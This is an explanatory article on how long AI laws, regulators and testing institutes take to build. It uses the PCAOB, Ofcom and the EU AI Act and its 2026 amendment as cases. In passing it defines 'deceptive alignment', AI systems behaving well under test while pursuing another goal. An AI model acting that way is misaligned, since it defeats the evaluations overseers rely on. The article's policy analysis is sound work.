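# How long AI legislation, regulators and safety institutes take to build

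## The argument for starting early and the institutions it concerns

Governments control artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, technical standards, regulators and bodies that test AI systems, all of which take time to set up. A parliament has to pass the law, engineers from rival companies have to agree on the standard, and a new agency has to find money, a director and staff who understand the systems they will check. *Build time* means the time from the first formal proposal or announcement of an institution or rule to a stated later milestone, such as the day a law starts to bind companies. People who work on AI policy disagree about what these build times imply, because AI systems improve from month to month.

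### The case for starting before there is proof

The argument for starting early is that institutions that could control dangerous AI take years to build, and dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner. One such capability is guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A government that waits for proof of danger would then still be drafting laws and hiring staff when the danger comes, so it has to begin without proof. The argument depends on *lead time*, which is how far ahead of a capability's arrival work must start for the institution to be ready.

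Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". The group included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and *Science* published the paper in May 2024. They pointed out that societies took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI. They wanted governments to be able to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, halt it when worrying capabilities appear, and require security that would keep out state hackers, and they wrote that governments "should build these capacities now".

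Bengio and colleagues doubted that governments could quickly acquire the expertise to test advanced AI reliably, so they wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. A developer would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that its system stays within acceptable risk. Companies would also promise to take specific safety measures if specific capabilities appeared, and these promises would cover the time until regulations were complete.

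The *International AI Safety Report*, a review that governments launched after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reproduces an early wording of it. Measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared". On the risk of humans losing control over AI systems, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) comes close to a lead-time argument. If the risk is real, resolving it will take substantial advance work, including work on evaluation and governance capacity, and waiting until the risk is clear "would not necessarily leave enough time for this advance work". The passage is limited to scenarios in which progress is extremely rapid and "deceptive alignment" is common, meaning roughly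 that AI systems behave well under test while pursuing some other goal.

A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best AI systems improve significantly month by month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They presented the claim about legislation as common knowledge and listed no cases.

By July 2026 the argument had reached the United Nations. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that governments need science to guide their decisions but may get clear findings too late to use them, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", UN News reported in *‘The science is here’* (2026).

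People who favour starting early acknowledge that it has risks. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and they describe a case where this may be happening. Some current rules base a developer's duties to manage risk on how much computing power was used to train its model. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them use more computing power when answering, so a training threshold may miss some of the models its drafters meant to cover.

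*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that early precautions are more likely to backfire, but that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable where the harm would be severe. The researchers address some risks now and defer others until they know more about the relevant capabilities. They expect to foresee the deferred risks in time, provided safety research also speeds up. Their approach therefore also depends on having enough lead time, but for technical fixes, which a laboratory can begin without anyone's vote.

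### Doubts about the hurry

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known doubters. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that transformative effects would come "on the timescale of decades". Someone has to turn a new method into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners had electric power for nearly 40 years before the gains showed up in productivity statistics, because they first had to redesign their factories around it.

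Narayanan and Kapoor also thought people read too much into test scores. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. They thought this showed very little about whether it could practise law, and called this kind of misreading "a driver of much hype about imminent economic transformation".

They do support regulation. When AI enters a new area where mistakes have serious consequences, they write, "we can and must regulate" it, and they cite the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, which was followed by new curbs on trading. Responding after the event in this way works if the first event is survivable and the response comes quickly. They oppose drastic intervention based on the premise that superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because they think such intervention would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

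Other writers ask policymakers to wait for better evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) collects several of these calls and replies that postponing rules on transparency and accountability for lack of evidence is counterproductive. This is a good argument for those rules, since they are one way of getting the evidence, but it is a much weaker argument for rules that ban or license something.

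The doubters' position has since moved. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects, and they want serious reform of existing institutions. The two camps now agree on more than they seem to, including that institutions are slow, but Kapoor and his co-authors think this slows the technology's effects, while Bengio and his co-authors think it leaves the public exposed. Much depends on whether a given danger can arise before organisations change. Mass replacement of office workers probably can't, but a criminal can use a capable model without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

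### The kinds of institution

A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes. It imposes duties on specified parties and usually sets penalties. The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive example for AI. It sorts AI systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on *high-risk AI systems*, which are those intended for use in a listed sensitive area or as a safety part of a regulated product. Separate duties cover the makers of *general-purpose AI models*, such as large language models, which can do many kinds of task. South Korea and California have passed narrower laws. A statute legally exists from its *entry into force*, but each duty binds the people it covers only from its *date of application*, which can be much later.

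A *technical standard* turns a general requirement into steps that an engineer can follow and an auditor can check. A statute may require a system to be accurate and robust, but it rarely explains how to measure either. In the EU, the European Commission, the Union's executive, asks standards organisations to provide this detail in a *harmonised standard*. Companies need not use the standard, but those that do gain a *presumption of conformity* once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This means the authorities presume that the company complies with the matching legal duty. By October 2026 the Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models and had instead pointed companies to a code of practice, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The code offers practical guidance on compliance but cannot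 give companies a presumption of conformity.

A *regulator* enforces the statute. It can typically demand documents, open an investigation, order a product off the market and fine the company that sold it. The power to fine makes companies take the other powers seriously, but it is slow to use because officials have to gather evidence, hear the company's side and write a decision that will survive an appeal. A legislature may also delay or withhold this power. Most of the AI Act's penalties became available in August 2025, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, fines on providers of general-purpose models were not among them. A regulator can therefore exist well before its *first use*, the first time it does its core job on a real case.

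An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to block a model. Britain's AI Security Institute is the leading example. Because nobody is required to obey it, such an institute can start work without a statute, but it needs companies' consent to run a *pre-deployment test*, an outside evaluation of a model before its public release.

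Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how fragile that consent is. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The American government had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's staff and skills stayed the same throughout. Most countries have no comparable institute. The United Nations panel found that many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and it described the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic".

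### How the EU, a national parliament and a ministry make rules

Normally, only the European Commission can propose an EU regulation. It publishes a full draft and sends it to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Each works out its own position, usually with many amendments. Negotiators from the two then meet the Commission in closed sessions, known as trilogues, to negotiate a common text. Parliament and the Council each vote on the result, their presidents sign it, and the EU publishes it in the Official Journal. It enters into force 20 days later unless the text names another date.

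The AI Act followed this route. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI uses by risk, and Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models, among other changes. The slow procedure gave lawmakers a chance to catch up with the technology, but it also meant renegotiating the bargain.

Lawmakers set the Act's rules to apply in stages after publication, with bans on certain practices first, duties for general-purpose models next, and most duties for high-risk systems last. In 2026 Parliament and Council amended the Act to delay the high-risk duties, partly because the harmonised standards were late. As a regulation, the Act binds companies in every member state without separate national laws, but national governments still have to appoint and pay many of the authorities that enforce it.

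Fewer parties have to agree to a national act. In Britain a bill passes through the House of Commons and the House of Lords and then receives royal assent. In the United States both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. A government with a secure majority can pass a bill quickly. But national bills also fail more easily. In many countries a bill lapses when the legislature dissolves for an election, and its sponsors have to begin again.

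A ministry's rule is quicker still, because an earlier statute has already granted the ministry the power to write it. Officials draft the rule, often publish it for comment, revise it and issue it, usually with little or no involvement from the legislature. China has made most of its AI-specific rules this way. But a ministry cannot go beyond the parent statute, and a later minister can rewrite the rule. A comparison that times a ministry's rule from its first draft and an EU regulation from the Commission's proposal leaves out the years spent on the statute that authorized the ministry's rule.

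### What depends on the measurement

If a dangerous capability will arrive in three years and a working regulator takes five years to build, a government that starts today will be two years late, and every month of waiting adds a month without protection. If the same government could build the regulator in one year in an emergency, it could wait two more years, watch how the technology develops and write better rules. Waiting therefore does more harm when build times are long and fixed than when they are short or governments can shorten them at will.

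Real cases are more complicated than this arithmetic. Nobody knows the arrival date in advance, and it may be hard to recognise even afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 safety report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This gives a date for the companies' suspicion but does not prove that the models could provide such help. The parts of the regulatory system also depend on one another. A testing institute can hire while parliament debates, but an auditor cannot check a product against a standard that a committee has not finished. One late part can delay several others, so the total time is neither the sum of the separate build times nor simply the longest of them.

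Dated records are also much more direct evidence of how long laws and institutions took to build than of whether they could have been built faster. A law that took three years may have needed all three, or it may have spent two of them waiting while politicians dealt with more urgent matters.

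## When an institution counts as operational

The build time of a new public body runs from a start date to an end date, and there are several possible choices for each. A minister announces the body, and a statute or an order legally creates it. Its head is appointed and hires the first staff. The body's first use is when those staff test a model or inspect a company. Companies have to obey it from a certain date, and eventually it punishes one that has not. It reaches full capacity last, when it has the people and equipment for its whole job.

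Institutions do not always pass these points in that order. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began preparing to regulate online safety in 2020, when the government confirmed it for the role. By March 2023, while Parliament was still debating the online safety bill, Ofcom had 346 full-time-equivalent staff on the work and had spent about £56 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023). It could not enforce the new duties until it had published the accompanying codes of practice, and it did not expect the whole regime to operate before 2025. Measured from 2020, its build time is therefore about three years if the end point is having staff in place, and at least five if it is full operation.

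### The American audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies on US stock markets. It is a useful example because Congress wrote deadlines into the law that created it. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and its accounts proved unreliable even though an outside auditor had certified them. On 17 January 2002 Harvey Pitt, who chaired the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed a private body to oversee auditors, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. Congress passed a tougher version, which Pitt had opposed, and President Bush signed it into law as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002.

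The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the SEC 90 days to appoint the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and 270 days to determine that the board had the capacity to do its job. The board's duties began only once the SEC had made that determination (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7211*). The SEC named the members on 25 October 2002, day 87 (SEC, *Commission Announces Founding Members of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, 2002), and announced its determination on 25 April 2003, day 269 (SEC, 2003).

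Both steps took nearly all the time allowed, and neither is good evidence that the board was ready. A divided commission had chosen William Webster as chairman. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined allegations in *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002) that Pitt had withheld information about Webster's suitability. The dispute ended with both men resigning, according to Accountancy Age's *Delays hit US inspection of Big Four*. The board had only an acting chairman on the day the SEC found it capable. The SEC did not approve the board's rules for registering audit firms until July, as shown in the timeline in PCAOB's *The First 500 Days*, a board member's speech from May 2004.

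The PCAOB began inspecting audit firms before it had binding powers over them. Between June and December 2003 it carried out limited inspections of the four largest firms, with their consent, according to its *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms* (2004). The June date is slightly uncertain, because the SEC Historical Society has the team of 20 inspectors in place only by September. The sample was also small. The Historical Society puts it at four audits per firm, while Accounting Today's *PCAOB 2004 Inspections to Focus on Fraud, Documentation* reported about 16. From 22 October 2003, a US firm could not lawfully audit a listed company unless it had registered with the board, and registration gave the board authority over the firm.

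*PCAOB starts full inspections of auditing* reported that the first full inspections ran from May to November 2004. The board completed 99 that year, about a third of the pace it needed to cover every firm on schedule, according to Compliance Week. It issued its first disciplinary decision on 24 May 2005, against a New York firm that had concealed information from inspectors. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Accounting Oversight Board Takes First Disciplinary Action* (2005) reported that an accounting professor was surprised the first case had taken so long. By the end of 2006, the board had finished its first three-year inspection cycle, covering nearly 500 of the smaller American firms (PCAOB, 2007).

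| Milestone | Date | Months from Pitt's announcement (17 January 2002) | Months from the signing of the law (30 July 2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | 30 July 2002 | 6 | 0 |
| Members named | 25 October 2002 | 9 | 3 |
| First public meeting | 9 January 2003 | 12 | 5 |
| SEC finds the board capable | 25 April 2003 | 15 | 9 |
| First limited inspections begin | June 2003 | 17 | 10–11 |
| Registration compulsory | 22 October 2003 | 21 | 15 |
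| First full inspections begin | May 2004 | 28 | 21–22 |
| First disciplinary decision | 24 May 2005 | 40 | 34 |
| First three-year cycle complete | End of 2006 | 59 | 53 |

The June 2003 row marks when auditors first faced an outside check, and the October row marks when that check became mandatory. The SEC's determination gives the tidiest figure, nine months, but it mostly shows that the SEC met a deadline.

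### Where to start the clock

The start date is just as open to choice. Pitt's news conference was an announcement without a legal text. On 20 June 2002 the SEC voted to propose rules for a board of its own design (SEC, *Commission Formally Proposes Framework of a Public Accountability Board*, 2002), but the Act overtook that plan within weeks. The board came into legal existence 40 days after the SEC's vote, and its first disciplinary decision came 40 months after Pitt's news conference. Both intervals use correct dates, and either could be quoted as the time it took to create the American audit regulator.

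The date an institution's funding is approved can be a misleading marker of when it started operating. The SEC approved the board's first budget, and the company fee that would fund it, on 1 August 2003, after the limited inspections had begun. Until then, the board had relied on a Treasury loan. The Los Angeles Times story dates the board's formation to 2003, which leaves out the legislation.

A start date can also be too recent. Congress drafted, debated and passed the Act in under six months, but according to the SEC Historical Society, the Act drew on 30 years of conclusions by congressional committees and expert panels. Lawmakers can move fast when they have already identified the problem and worked out remedies, so a short build time like this is weak evidence that a government starting from nothing could do the same.

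### Initial and full capability

The American military uses two dates to mark when a weapon delivered in stages is ready. A system reaches *initial operational capability* when some of the units due to receive it have it and can use and maintain it, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. It reaches *full operational capability* when all of them do. By analogy, a testing institute that can examine one company's model for one danger has initial capability, even if it needs years more to cover every leading company and every danger in its remit.

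Military organisations use the same terms. President Trump re-established US Space Command on 29 August 2019, and it declared initial capability on 24 August 2021, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Space Command Reaches FOC While “Home” Remains TBD* reported. It reached full capability in December 2023, more than four years after it was re-established. The official criteria, in an announcement on the military's media service DVIDS, included having enough staff with the right skills. They also included being able to "set the conditions and requirements for the future fight", which an outsider would struggle to check.

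The Pentagon's office for data and AI reached full capability on 1 June 2022, four months after it opened. The memo that created it, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, took effect on 1 February, granted it initial capability from that day and set 1 June as the goal for full capability. Its head, Craig Martell, had been in the job for three days on 8 June, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Digital Transformation, AI Important in Keeping Battlefield Edge, Leaders Say*. Full capability therefore did not mean that the office was ready, because its head had not yet started work.

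British auditors had the same difficulty with the original Ofcom, which the government formed by merging five regulators. The government announced the merger in December 2000, a first Act created the body in March 2002, and it took over its powers on 29 December 2003, three years after the announcement. The National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006) gives no end date for the merger, because nobody could say exactly when integration was complete and normal business had resumed. Reorganisation work was still starting in September 2005.

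The auditors advised later mergers to appoint the board, the chief executive and the finance and personnel directors early, and to choose a realistic start date only once the leaders were in place. The Pentagon reversed that order. Government Executive's *How Do You Do a Start-Up in the Government?* (2016) adds that leaders of a new agency cannot create every capability up front and should begin with the basics. This is sensible, but it also means that a body can open on time by postponing the hard parts, so its opening date can overstate how ready it is.

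### Unfinished projects and famous ones

Average build times are misleading when they cover only completed institutions, because they leave out those that were abandoned or are still unfinished. Past proposals to reorganise the US government have not always been carried out, and full implementation can take years, according to GAO's *Government Reorganization*. Statisticians call a case *censored* when its full duration is unknown because it was unfinished or abandoned when last observed, as with AI bills that have stalled in a legislature.

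Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, includes each censored case for as long as it was observed. For each year, the analyst calculates what share of the projects still open at the start of the year did not finish during it. Multiplying these shares together gives the proportion still unfinished.

Suppose that three bills pass after one, two and four years, and that two others were still pending when last checked, one at three years and one at five. The median for the three that passed is two years. Survival analysis also counts the pending bills for as long as they were observed. One of the five bills passes after a year, which leaves 80 per cent pending, and one of the remaining four passes after two years, which leaves 60 per cent. The bill last checked at three years then drops out of the count, so the bill that passes after four years is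 one of two, which halves the share pending to 30 per cent. The share first falls below half at four years, so the median is four years, double the median for the bills that passed.

The method assumes that a bill that is no longer tracked would have passed at the same rate as the others. This is reasonable if the bill's sponsors are still pushing it, but wrong if the government has withdrawn it. It is better to treat abandonment as a separate outcome and report how many projects were abandoned as well as how long the rest took.

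Choosing famous cases also biases the sample. People who want an example of a new regulator think of the PCAOB, but a scandal sped up the bill that created it. In June 2002 the Senate's leaders could not find time to debate the bill before September. Then, on 25 June, the telephone company WorldCom admitted to overstating its earnings by more than $3.8 billion, and within three weeks the Senate had passed the bill by 97 votes to 0. Most proposals for a regulator have no such scandal behind them, and whether other agencies founded after shocks moved as fast is a separate question. The bias can also run the other way, since people remember notorious delays. The remedy is to list the cases before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every AI bill introduced in a given session, or every institute announced at a given summit alongside Britain's.

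### Steps that run in parallel

Adding up the stages of a project overstates its length when stages overlap. The PCAOB's registration rules took about four and a half months from proposal to SEC approval, and its staff built the online registration system in about six months, which adds up to more than ten. But the board launched the system on 17 July 2003, the day after the SEC approved the rules and a little over six months after the board started work, because staff wrote the software while the board wrote the rules.

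The total time is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, which engineers call the critical path:

T = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

Each C is the sum of the durations along one chain, in which each step must end before the next can begin. For example, a country that wants to inspect AI companies might need 24 months to pass the law. A committee then needs 18 months to write the technical standard, while the new agency spends 12 months hiring staff and 9 more training them. The first inspection requires both the standard and the trained staff, and takes 3 months.

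- Law, standard, inspection: 24 + 18 + 3 = 45 months
- Law, hiring, training, inspection: 24 + 12 + 9 + 3 = 48 months

The stages add up to 66 months, but some overlap, so the country completes its first inspection after 48. Passing the law six months sooner would bring that inspection forward by six months, while finishing the standard six months sooner would not change its date. Cutting six months from hiring would bring it forward by only three months, because the sequence of stages that includes the standard would then take the longest.

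Hiring and training during the parliamentary debate, as Ofcom did for online safety, would also save three months in this example. But a regulator that prepares early has to guess what Parliament will decide, and the calculation does not account for wrong guesses. Ministers kept changing the scope of the Online Safety Bill while Ofcom prepared for it, which was partly why Ofcom raised its estimate of the staff it needed from almost 350 to more than 450. The National Audit Office warned that further changes could leave a gap in Ofcom's preparations.

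Congress set the PCAOB's registration timetable in the statute. As the SEC explained when it considered the registration rules, registration became compulsory 180 days after the SEC's determination. That determination was due within 270 days, so firms would have to register by day 450 at the latest if the SEC met its deadline. They actually had to register by day 449, and a faster website could not have made that date earlier.

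### The milestones in use from here on

The durations below use five milestones, which public records usually date to the day or month. Full capacity is not one of them, because organisations declare it themselves and mean different things by it.

- **Proposal:** the first formal proposal or official announcement of the particular law or body. Earlier speeches and expert reports on the general problem do not count.
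- **Legal existence:** for a law, its entry into force. For a body, the date on which a statute, order or ministerial decision creates it.
- **First use:** the first real case, even if the company involved has volunteered.
- **Binding powers:** for a duty in a law, its date of application. For a body, the date from which companies must obey it. An AI safety institute that relies on companies' consent has no such date.
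- **First enforcement decision:** the first formal finding against a named party under the new powers, with or without a fine. Opening an investigation does not count.

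## Passing and applying the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act entered into force 39 months later, but most of the duties it places on companies took longer to apply. The last main group, for high-risk AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, will apply from August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

The table below counts completed months from the proposal. Its dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Parliament's implementation timeline, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

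| Milestone | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Council adopts its position | 6 December 2022 | 19 |
| Parliament adopts its position | 14 June 2023 | 25 |
| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 31 |
| Publication in the Official Journal | 12 July 2024 | 38 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Prohibitions apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
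| Enforcement powers over those models apply | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for listed high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products apply | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

### The first 39 months

The Council and Parliament worked on the draft at the same time. In the Council, the government holding the six-month presidency redrafts the text. Slovenia drafted a partial compromise on the first seven articles and three annexes, and presented it to the other governments on 30 November 2021, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2022). France took over the redrafting in January 2022, and the Council adopted its position in December under the Czech presidency.

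The Council agreed its position in December 2022, and Parliament agreed its own six months later, in June 2023. Trilogues could not start until both had a position, so quicker work by the governments in the Council would not have brought the Act forward.

The trilogues lasted just under six months. Agence Europe reported that negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks. The Council dates the agreement to 9 December.

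After the main political decisions were made, the Act took nearly eight more months to enter into force. Officials still had to settle technical details, translators had to produce every language version, and lawyer-linguists from Parliament and the Council had to edit the text before anyone could vote on it. In January 2024 Table.Media reported that negotiators on the EU's 102 unfinished laws had only until 9 February to reach agreement, because later texts would not be ready for the session starting on 22 April, Parliament's last before the June elections. The AI Act's negotiators had reached agreement two months before that deadline. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and the Act is dated 13 June.

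### Compared with other EU laws

The Act took nearly 38 months from proposal to signature. The average for all 415 laws signed in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term was 20 months over the same stages, according to the European Parliament's activity report for that term. Excluding emergency measures on the pandemic, Brexit and Ukraine, the average was 24 months.

Parliament and Council agreed the AI Act at first reading, the earliest of three possible rounds, so other laws agreed at that stage are a closer comparison. First-reading laws took 17 months on average, or 20 without the emergency files. In the previous term they took 18 months, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). The AI Act therefore took about twice as long as a typical law agreed at first reading.

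Most of those laws were much easier to pass. One authorised the Commission to vote for a capital increase at the European Investment Fund, and it went from proposal to signature in little more than a month. The AI Act was one of the few files on which more than four parliamentary committees gave opinions, in addition to those in charge of it. The averages also leave out the 43 proposals that the Commission withdrew during the term and the about 120 that were unfinished at the end of it. One unfinished proposal, on coordinating social security, dated from 2016. Negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on it twice, but the governments in the Council rejected it both times. A passage time of 38 months may not be especially slow for a broad and disputed proposal.

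### Adding general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 draft based its obligations on how an AI system was used, with strict requirements for software that screened job applicants but not for a spam filter. It had no rules for a model that other companies could build into thousands of different products.

A year before ChatGPT came out, the Council's Slovenian presidency had drafted an article on general-purpose AI systems, mainly to keep them outside the Act unless someone combined them with a high-risk application (Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021)). In May 2022 the French presidency deleted that article and proposed some obligations for general-purpose systems that might serve as high-risk ones (Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022)). POLITICO's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* described the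 chatbot as sending European rulemakers "back to the drawing board", but these drafts support Uuk's (2026) view, in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, that the story of ChatGPT blindsiding them is incomplete.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Council of the EU adopted its position on the Act six days later. The governments kept general-purpose systems in the Act but put off deciding how the high-risk requirements would apply to them. A later implementing act would specify this after a consultation and an impact assessment, according to the Council's press release (2022). Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, told Table.Media (2023) that the Council had still thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. He guessed that quite a few governments had since changed their minds.

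Parliament did most of the rewriting in the spring of 2023. Tudorache and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, gave colleagues a plan to place more obligations on general-purpose AI, Firstpost reported. They were still proposing changes on 17 April, according to ThePrint. Members postponed their committee vote from 26 April because of ChatGPT and similar systems (Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*), and voted on 11 May.

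That postponement delayed the 39-month procedure by only 15 days. The new rules probably added more time in the trilogues. France and Germany opposed rules that they said would needlessly handicap local companies, and Fortune (2023) called the balance between protecting European start-ups and limiting risks to society a key sticking point. The start-ups included France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. But the trilogues for the whole Act took less than six months, which limits how much delay the dispute over general-purpose models could have caused.

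The slow procedure also gave Parliament time to respond to ChatGPT. The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard University, thought it fortunate that ChatGPT appeared while Parliament was still deliberating, because members could fill a significant gap in the draft. If the Act had taken the 20 months typical of a non-urgent first-reading law, it would have been signed in December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release. It would probably have contained no more on general-purpose models than the Council's position did.

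This was luck, and better drafting could have made it unnecessary. Some experts told Firstpost that the risks had always been clear and that they had warned EU officials about them when work on the Act began. Even though lawmakers already had a bill in front of them when ChatGPT was released, duties for general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after the release, and the powers to enforce them 44 months after it. A legislature that started drafting only after such a release would need longer, unless it worked much faster than the EU did.

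### Transition periods

Lawmakers deliberately built the rest of the time into the Act. Companies had six months from entry into force to stop prohibited practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and makers of general-purpose models had a year. The original text allowed two years for listed high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and three for high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

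A transition period gives companies time to redesign a system, test it and write the technical documentation. Standards committees and national governments also need time to prepare. Lawmakers could have chosen shorter periods, but that would not have sped up any of this work. Of the 87 months, 36 were notice that lawmakers chose to give, so treating the whole period as the time the EU needs to make a rule is misleading.

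The duties applied to makers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for another year.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. But if a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and those authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, 111 months after the proposal.

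### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Under the Act as first passed, the duties for listed high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. According to the compliance website Agent Liability EU, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation to amend the Act, on 19 November 2025. If Parliament and Council did not adopt it in time, the original date would stand, so companies had to prepare for two possible deadlines 16 months apart.

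The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March (European Parliament (2026)). The governments wanted to finish by 1 August, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. In mid-April the Council's presidency asked them for room to compromise on five open topics, including who should supervise an AI system when the same company made both the system and its underlying model (Council of the EU (2026)). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May.

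Sources disagree about when the legislators adopted the amendment. The European Parliament's implementation timeline gives 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, which is the authoritative text, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June (European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). The presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, because the legislators had shortened the usual 20-day wait to three days as a matter of urgency. With the usual wait, it would have missed the deadline by more than a week.

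| Stage | AI Act, days | Digital Omnibus on AI, days |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to the later of the two positions | 784 | 127 |
| Later position to political agreement | 178 | 42 |
| Political agreement to entry into force | 236 | 81 |
| Total | 1,198 | 250 |

In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU moved the date for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for high-risk AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They explained in the preamble that standards, common specifications, other guidance and the national authorities were late. They added that keeping the August 2026 date would have put the effective application of the duties at risk and could have raised costs significantly.

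Under other changes, companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements under the separate machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Parliament and Council rejected some of the proposed relief. For example, they restored the requirement that providers register a system in an EU database when they consider it exempt from the high-risk category.

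The same institutions took 39 months to make the Act and eight months to change it. The change was easier because the main decision was to move dates, and everyone was under pressure to act before the duties took effect. The faster timeline doesn't show that the EU could have written the whole Act in eight months.

The amendment's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, is better evidence of how fast the EU can make a new rule. Parliament added the ban during the negotiations, and it was not in the Commission's proposal, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It has applied since 2 December 2026, less than 13 months after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The Act's original prohibitions took 45 months from proposal to application. The drafters of the ban could rely on the Act's existing definitions, penalties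 and authorities, and few politicians wanted to defend the practice. A new duty that divided governments, as the rules for general-purpose models did, would probably take longer even as an amendment.

### The case against the delay

One objection to the Omnibus is that it postponed deadlines without producing the missing standards or appointing authorities. In October 2026, three months after the amendment took effect, the standards bodies published one harmonised standard, on quality management, while the rest were still in development. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin to apply in December 2027 whether or not the other standards are ready. The legislators told the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but that does not guarantee they will be. If the work is late again, the legislators will have to decide again whether to postpone the duties,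 and they now have a precedent for doing so.

The precedent may also lead companies to take the next deadline less seriously. Lewis Silkin advised its readers not to treat the extension as a reason to delay, because risk management and technical documentation take considerable time to build. The advice is sound, but the August 2026 deadline moved six days before it was due, and companies that had waited got the same extension as those that had prepared.

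Another objection is that the original dates should have stood because people needed the protection. The high-risk category covers systems that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit, and people subject to those decisions must wait another 16 months for safeguards. The exemption for existing systems will make the wait much longer for some of them. Under the original dates, a hiring tool launched in January 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from its first day. Its provider can now keep selling the same type and model after December 2027 without meeting them, unless the design changes significantly.

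However, keeping the August 2026 date would have protected people less than it might seem. Companies would have had legal duties without the standards that explain how to meet them, and some countries would have had no authority ready to check compliance. These gaps are a strong reason for some delay, but a weaker reason to exempt the systems that companies launch during the delay. The legislators could have postponed the duties without enlarging the exemption.

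## AI laws outside the EU: those that passed, stalled or died

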